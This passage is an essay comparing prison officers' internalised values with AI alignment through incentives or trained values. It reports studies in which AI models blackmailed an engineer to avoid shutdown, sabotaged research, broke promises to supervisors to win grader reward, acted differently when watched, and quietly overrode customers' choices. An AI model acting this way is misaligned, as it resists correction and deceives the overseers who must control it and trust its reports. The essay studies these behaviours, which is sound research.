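Socialisation does have some effect. *Rule Following and Discretion at Government's Frontlines*, which also studied police officers and caseworkers, reports that many changed how strictly they tended to follow rules, and that some influences within the organisation were associated with how strict they became. Goncalves and Tuttle (2024), in *Police Work and Political Identity*, give stronger causal evidence. They linked civil service exam records to voting and campaign donations. One of their methods compares people just on either side of a cutoff, who should be similar in other respects. Joining a police force made people more likely to register as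 Republicans, give to Republican campaigns and vote. So the job can change people's values, though party loyalty is very different from how an officer treats a suspect, and the police department may not have intended the political change.

Given this evidence, careful recruitment at the Bureau probably deserves more of the credit than DiIulio gave it. A state prison system could copy the Bureau's award ceremonies and common training in a few years, but it might get little from them if it had to hire from a different pool of applicants.

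### When values point in different directions

Committed officials can also want something other than what the principal wants. As an illustration, treat the two goals as directions, with an angle θ between them. An official on flat pay (with c = 1) works with strength v towards their own goal, and the part that helps the principal is v·cos θ. A bonus b for serving the principal adds b to this. With v = 0.8:

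| Angle between the goals | Useful effort, flat pay | Useful effort, bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (same goal) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60° | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 90° (unrelated goals) | 0 | 0.2 |
| 120° | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The official is equally dedicated in every row. At 120 degrees, more dedication does more harm, and useful effort falls to −0.6 if v rises to 1.2. With v at 0.8, a bonus of 0.4 only cancels the harm, and in the earlier example that bonus costs 0.32 in compensation for risk.

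Elections can change whether officials share the president's politics while leaving them in their jobs. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, used this to measure how political alignment affects performance. They matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. The party mix of political appointees changed sharply with each new president, but that of career civil servants hardly changed, so many of them ended up working under the other party. The study then examined over a million contracts handled by more than 15,000 procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government, and compared each officer's results under presidents of the officer's own party with the same officer's results under other presidents.

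Contracts ran over their initial cost by 18.6% on average. Overruns were about 1.1 percentage points lower when the officer and the president belonged to the same party, which is roughly 6% of the average overrun. For contracts of at least $25,000, where an officer's judgement probably matters more, the difference was 1.8 points. Sharing the president's party had no clear effect on delays overall, but it reduced delays on longer contracts by 1.7 points, or about 4% of the average delay. The effect on overruns was similar in the transitions from Bush to Obama and from Obama to Trump.

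This is the best evidence that the value term is more than a label. Besley and Ghatak had predicted in 2005 that a change of regime could demotivate public officials, so nobody added v afterwards to fit the result. Spenkuch and colleagues also checked whether ordinary incentives might explain the result. Misaligned officers did not get heavier workloads or harder contracts, and good performance counted no less towards their promotion. In a large federal staff survey, groups with more Democrats reported more effort and a stronger sense of mission under Democratic presidents. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had to estimate party affiliation from sex, minority status and department.

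The pattern is hard to reconcile with theories in which officials simply enjoy working for the government, since they still worked for it after the election. They seem to care about what the government produces. But the effect is small, and officers did most of their job about as well under a president they had probably voted against. That may be because of professional habits, as DiIulio would expect, or because purchases such as office cleaning rarely involve party politics.

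### Resisting the principal

A misaligned official can do harm as well as lose enthusiasm. Brehm and Gates distinguish dissent shirking, which is not working because one opposes a policy, from sabotage, which is work that produces negative output. In the illustration, useful effort is zero under dissent shirking and negative under sabotage.

Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, asked Brazilian federal officials about such resistance in 2017. Michel Temer was then president. He had taken office after an impeachment that many observers considered undemocratic, and his approval rating fell to 3% in some polls. About 1,700 officials answered the relevant questions. They were asked to imagine management insisting on a policy that they were convinced was against the public interest and could do serious harm. They then rated how often they would object to management,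 quit, or resist in secret, from 0 (never) to 4 (always or almost always). Secret resistance included not carrying out the policy, so it covers some dissent shirking as well as sabotage. The survey also measured public service motivation, a disposition to serve the public interest, with 16 questions on topics such as willingness to make sacrifices for society.

| Response | Would do it "often" or more | Change in rating per extra point of public service motivation |
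|---|---|---|
| Voice (objecting to management) | 64% | +0.67 |
| Exit (quitting) | 34% | +0.50 |
| Sabotage (secret resistance) | 24–38%, depending on the form | +0.19 |

More motivated officials were more willing to do all three, but the link with sabotage was by far the weakest. Officials who were closely supervised or thought they could easily lose their jobs were less willing to sabotage a policy. Leaders who built enthusiasm for the agency's mission tended to have staff with higher public service motivation, which in turn was linked to a greater willingness to sabotage. If that link is causal, methods like Carlson's would make it harder for a later director to redirect an agency, whether the new direction is good or bad.

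These are stated intentions, and it is easy to tell a survey that one would resign on principle. The scale also suits quitting poorly, since few people quit "often". Only 15% of the officials invited responded, and people who like to appear public-spirited may have exaggerated both their motivation and their courage. The correlations do not show that motivation causes resistance.

Schuster and colleagues see motivated officials as a short-run safeguard against bad principals. These officials can argue against a corrupt or harmful order, and obstruct it if that fails. But the safeguard weakens over time because they are also more inclined to leave, and those who remain resist less, so a government that wants to do harm may only have to wait.

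The opposing view is that voters choose governments to set priorities, and officials who secretly block a lawful policy put their own preferences above the voters'. Finer's case for outside control rests on this kind of worry. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that officials may call a policy unprincipled when they merely disagree with it, and they chose Temer's government partly to avoid that difficulty. But the difficulty remains, because they asked what officials would do when convinced that a policy is harmful, and mistaken officials can be just as convinced as those who are right.

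The method of resistance matters more here than the official's sincerity. An official who objects openly or resigns leaves the decision with the principal. Both are compatible with democratic control, and most of the resistance that public service motivation predicted in Brazil was of this kind. Secret sabotage takes the decision away from the principal and hides the fact, so nobody else can check whether the official was right. It may still be justified against a government that is breaking the law, but an agency can't recruit or train people to sabotage only bad orders. An officer who quietly frustrates a brutal warden may believe he is serving the prison, and so may one who does the same to a warden he thinks too soft on inmates.

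## What the prison study suggests about AI systems, and where the comparison fails

DiIulio presents evidence that the Bureau developed staff who served its mission even when nobody was watching them or paying them extra. If so, a developer might be able to do the same with an AI model, and would then need to watch and reward less of what the model does. In this comparison, the developer or user is the principal and the model is the agent.

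At best, the Bureau shows that internalised values can produce good conduct in people. Its audits, dismissals and recruitment probably explain some of that conduct, and a method that works on prison officers may not work on AI models. The argument for instilling values in AI models therefore needs evidence from the models themselves.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here, a model's "values" are dispositions that shape what it does across many situations, whether or not it has feelings or a conscience.

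### The case for incentives

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) notes that a principal ultimately cares about what an agent does, although people usually describe AI alignment as giving a system the right goals. An agent whose goals differ from the principal's can still act well if it gains from doing so.

*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) argued that training alone could not remove conflicts between a model and its users, because a developer trains one set of values into a model that millions of people with different values use. Just 40 contractors supplied the alignment data for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Phelps and Ranson proposed giving users more information about what the model does, and giving the model external incentives, much as a company pays a salesperson a bonus.

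They looked for such conflicts in an imaginary online shop, where GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had to choose one of two products for a customer while representing a company. In one version the company was OpenAI, and the customer preferred a Nazi propaganda film to a romantic comedy. In the other the company was Shell, the customer wanted an electric car, and the instructions described the model as a climate sceptic committed to Shell's profits. The model had to explain its choice, and the instructions stated whether the customer, the company, both or neither would see the explanation. They ran each version 480 times.

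The models consistently chose the romantic comedy. In the Shell version, they sometimes overrode the customer, depending partly on who would read their explanation. Phelps's *From Social Brains to Agent Societies* describes a model that chose the petrol car when only Shell would read its explanation, and was more likely to choose the electric one when the customer would read it.

The economic model predicts conduct that changes with the audience. But the experiment offered no bonuses or penalties, so it found a conflict without testing whether incentives would resolve it. Shell's "values" were also only a few sentences of instructions, which makes the model more like an employee with two bosses than one with personal convictions.

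Phelps's later essay is more specific about incentives. A company that runs an AI agent could post a bond and lose it if an audit uncovers misconduct. Customers could pay in stages, after automatic checks on the work. Evaluators could test a model again days or weeks later and take back part of the payment if it fails. Phelps acknowledges that most such rewards now go to the agent's operator rather than the agent. These rewards give a company a reason to supply a well-behaved model, but the company still has to find a way to make one.

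*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economic approach to systems in which one AI model delegates parts of a task to others. The supervising model may not see the text the others worked from or their reasoning, and it cannot read their dispositions from their parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour. The paper recommends better monitoring and feedback on results to deal with hidden actions, and screening to find models whose good behaviour is superficial.

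The paper illustrates the value of bonuses with a gold miner. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from 1/3 to 2/3, and any other find is worth $500. Working hard lowers the miner's utility by 10 units, and a wage of w adds √w. According to the paper, a $100 bonus for a $2,000 find is enough to make the miner work hard, and it raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

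This is a mistake. Hard work raises the chance of earning the bonus by only a third, so a bonus of w dollars makes the miner work hard only if √w/3 is at least 10, which means w must be at least $900. The employer would pay this bonus two-thirds of the time, for an expected profit of 1,500 − 600 = $900, which is less than the profit from paying nothing and accepting little effort. The error doesn't affect the general case for studying AI systems this way, but the corrected example supports DiIulio's position better than the paper's, because this employer needs a miner who wants to find gold.

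*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) makes the broadest case for incentives. It argues that institutions such as property rights make "theft more expensive than trade" without making people less greedy. The same approach would let developers get good conduct from a model without first giving it good values. But this works only if penalties affect the model's behaviour and somebody detects its misconduct.

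### Why pay and monitoring may not transfer

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives would work on AI agents, for two reasons. First, a profit share works on a manager because the manager wants money. An AI agent has no such wish unless somebody builds it in, and doing so could create the conflict of interest that incentives are supposed to solve. Second, many failures of AI agents come from incompetence rather than disloyalty. A bonus won't help a customer-service agent that gives wrong information because a question is unfamiliar.

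AI agents are hard to monitor because they can work faster and in greater numbers than human supervisors can follow, and people often use them for work that is hard to evaluate. Other AI systems could monitor them, but Kolt points out that those systems can fail in the same ways.

The economic models also leave out much of what people fear from AI. They usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, that the agent is no more capable than the principal, and that courts will enforce the contract. A warden knows roughly what an officer could do on a night shift, but the developer of a very capable AI system may not know what it could do. Because the theory takes the list of possible actions as given, it cannot show whether any are missing. The economic models' results also depend heavily on their details, as the miner's bonus shows. They are useful for finding places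 where an AI agent could exploit its principal's ignorance, but they are little help in estimating how much damage it would do.

### Training a model on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for the values side. Earlier versions of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues gave an older version, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of further training. They then measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime in three tests that gave it the chance to do so.

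| Further training | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

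Training on examples of good conduct alone helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons helped much more. Training on examples of advice worked as well as training on examples with reasons, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. In the advice examples, a user was tempted to break a rule or escape oversight, and the AI talked it through with them, so the model was taught nothing directly about its own dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct.

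That looks more like forming a character than training a specific response. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A model could learn to recite such a document without acting on it, just as DiIulio's six employees could have known the discipline policy without following it. But models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had absorbed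 some of it.

Other results suggest that the models had not internalised the values very deeply. They gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The improvements lasted through later RL, but Kutasov and colleagues chose RL tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the rewards and the values favoured the same behaviour. They do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat for a high score if its training tasks encouraged cheating. A prison would have much the same problem if it taught its officers decency and then promoted the brutal ones.

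### When the reward becomes the goal

An officer's incentives and values are largely separate. In the earlier formula, e = (b + v)/c, a warden can raise the bonus b without changing v, the officer's own commitment. In RL the two are not separate, because training uses the reward to change the model's parameters. A model in use normally receives no reward, so b is zero, leaving only v, which earlier rewards helped to form.

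The same rewards could have formed different values. A model that scored well for honest answers may have become disposed to be honest, or to produce whatever a grader will score highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second disposition reward-seeking and presents a way to tell the two apart.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

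| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version behaved much like the agent in the economic model. It kept its word when it had learned that honesty scores well, and rarely otherwise. This also qualifies Kolt's argument that AI agents lack the self-interest that incentives depend on. RL can produce something that works like self-interest, though it is directed at a score rather than money.

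A general tendency to obey any authority does not explain the result. The researchers also ran coding tests in which the grader, the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law conflicted on trivial matters such as the style of quotation marks. During RL, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between the other authorities changed little.

The study is limited evidence about the models people use. These versions of o3 had no safety training, and safety training might have weakened the tendency. A reader commenting on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a post about the study, quotes a more reassuring result from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs that a model was thinking about a grader, the changes were mostly in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious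 increase in misconduct.

However, more RL may strengthen reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model of training, suggests that more varied tasks make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose training includes 50 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind earns rewards only there, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn them on all 50. Kutasov and colleagues found that variety in safety training improved behaviour, so variety may strengthen good values as well as reward-seeking, and a rising test score does not show which has grown.

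Test results are hard to trust when a model seeks reward, because it will behave well whenever it recognises a test. If developers punish the misconduct they find, the model may learn only where misconduct gets caught. DiIulio faced a milder version of this problem, since staff knew that a professor was asking the questions. Kutasov and colleagues' results are somewhat harder to attribute to reward-seeking, because their best training set consisted of advice to users and contained no dilemmas like those in the tests. A more direct check would be to give models trained this way opposite beliefs about what graders reward, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether they stay honest.

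### What staff have and models lack

Recruits to the Bureau arrived as adults who had already learned much about right and wrong, and Oberfield's work on police officers suggests that what recruits bring with them matters more than what the organisation teaches. Pretraining is the nearest thing a model has to an upbringing. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on its pretraining when safety training has not covered a situation, and that Claude's bad conduct came partly from science fiction about dangerous AIs. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also emphasises what a model is like before heavy RL. One of its themes is that the rich get richer, as one would expect if a model tries its existing tendencies more often and so has more chances to be rewarded for them. DiIulio's critics would recognise the point about recruitment, but an AI developer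 can change a model's pretraining as well as choose which model to train further.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, sees an advantage for AI over human agents. Human principals and agents each have their own values, so some conflict is inherent in their relationship. A model has only the objectives that people program into it, and conflict arises because nobody can specify an objective completely. But the o3 results suggest that a model can pick up an unintended aim from training, so by the time people use it, it may have an aim of its own, much as a prison officer does.

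A model has no older colleagues whose respect it could lose, so a large part of what DiIulio meant by culture has no clear counterpart in a single model. A model has no career either, but Højmark and colleagues describe something similar. A model might please its graders to avoid being changed or to gain influence later, like a deputy warden who behaves well until he runs his own prison.

Punishment is different too, since dismissal and jail have no obvious equivalent for a model. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warn of "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost because an AI system of uncertain moral status works among the officials. They argue that this results from how people design the technology and the institution, and is not inevitable. An agency that uses AI could still name a person who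 answers for what it does.

These differences don't prove that a model can't have dependable values. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that strange motives might be reliable enough. Image-recognition systems make mistakes that no human would make, but can still work adequately on pictures unlike those they learned from. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an image system has no reason to behave differently when someone checks it.

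DiIulio could not separate the effects of the Bureau's methods, but AI developers are much better placed to do this with theirs. Kutasov and colleagues could remove one step from their training and measure the difference, and Højmark and colleagues could give opposite beliefs to identical copies of a model. But every copy of a model shares the same flaws, whereas the Bureau's officers differed from one another, so a bad officer might have had decent colleagues.

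### Values that override the principal

A model with strong values of its own may resist its principal, as some of the committed officials in the Brazilian survey said they would. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused to pick a Nazi propaganda film, which few people will mind, but a model with mistaken values would override its user in the same way. Phelps and Ranson also found the newer GPT-4 more rigid than GPT-3.5. How a model resists matters too. The order form in their experiment had no option to decline, so the models picked the customer's second choice. This was closer to quiet substitution than to open objection, and in half the conditions the customer would not see why the models had done it.

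Anthropic's training examples encourage open objection. To produce some of them, Kutasov and colleagues instructed Claude to oppose deception and argue loudly against unjust rules, but to leave the final decision to humans by default. In a sample from a model trained on this advice, the AI learns that its company is about to shut it down. It considers blackmail, rejects it as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepts the shutdown because the company's leaders have authorised it.

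This rules out the secret sabotage that worries critics of committed officials, but it also gives up some protection against bad principals. A corrupt warden would hear the model's objections and still get his way. Letting the model refuse openly would restore some of that protection. But a model's refusal could have a far greater effect than one officer's resignation. If copies of the same model did most of the work in every prison, they might all refuse at once, and the agency might have nobody to replace them.

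Training has to instil a willingness to leave decisions to humans, as it does other values, and a reward-seeking model would appear willing whenever it expected a grader to approve. Some controls do not depend on the model's willingness. Phelps suggests, for example, that an AI agent in charge of money should need a human co-signature for any large or unusual payment. That would limit a model whose training had failed, provided it could not forge the signature or talk the human into signing.
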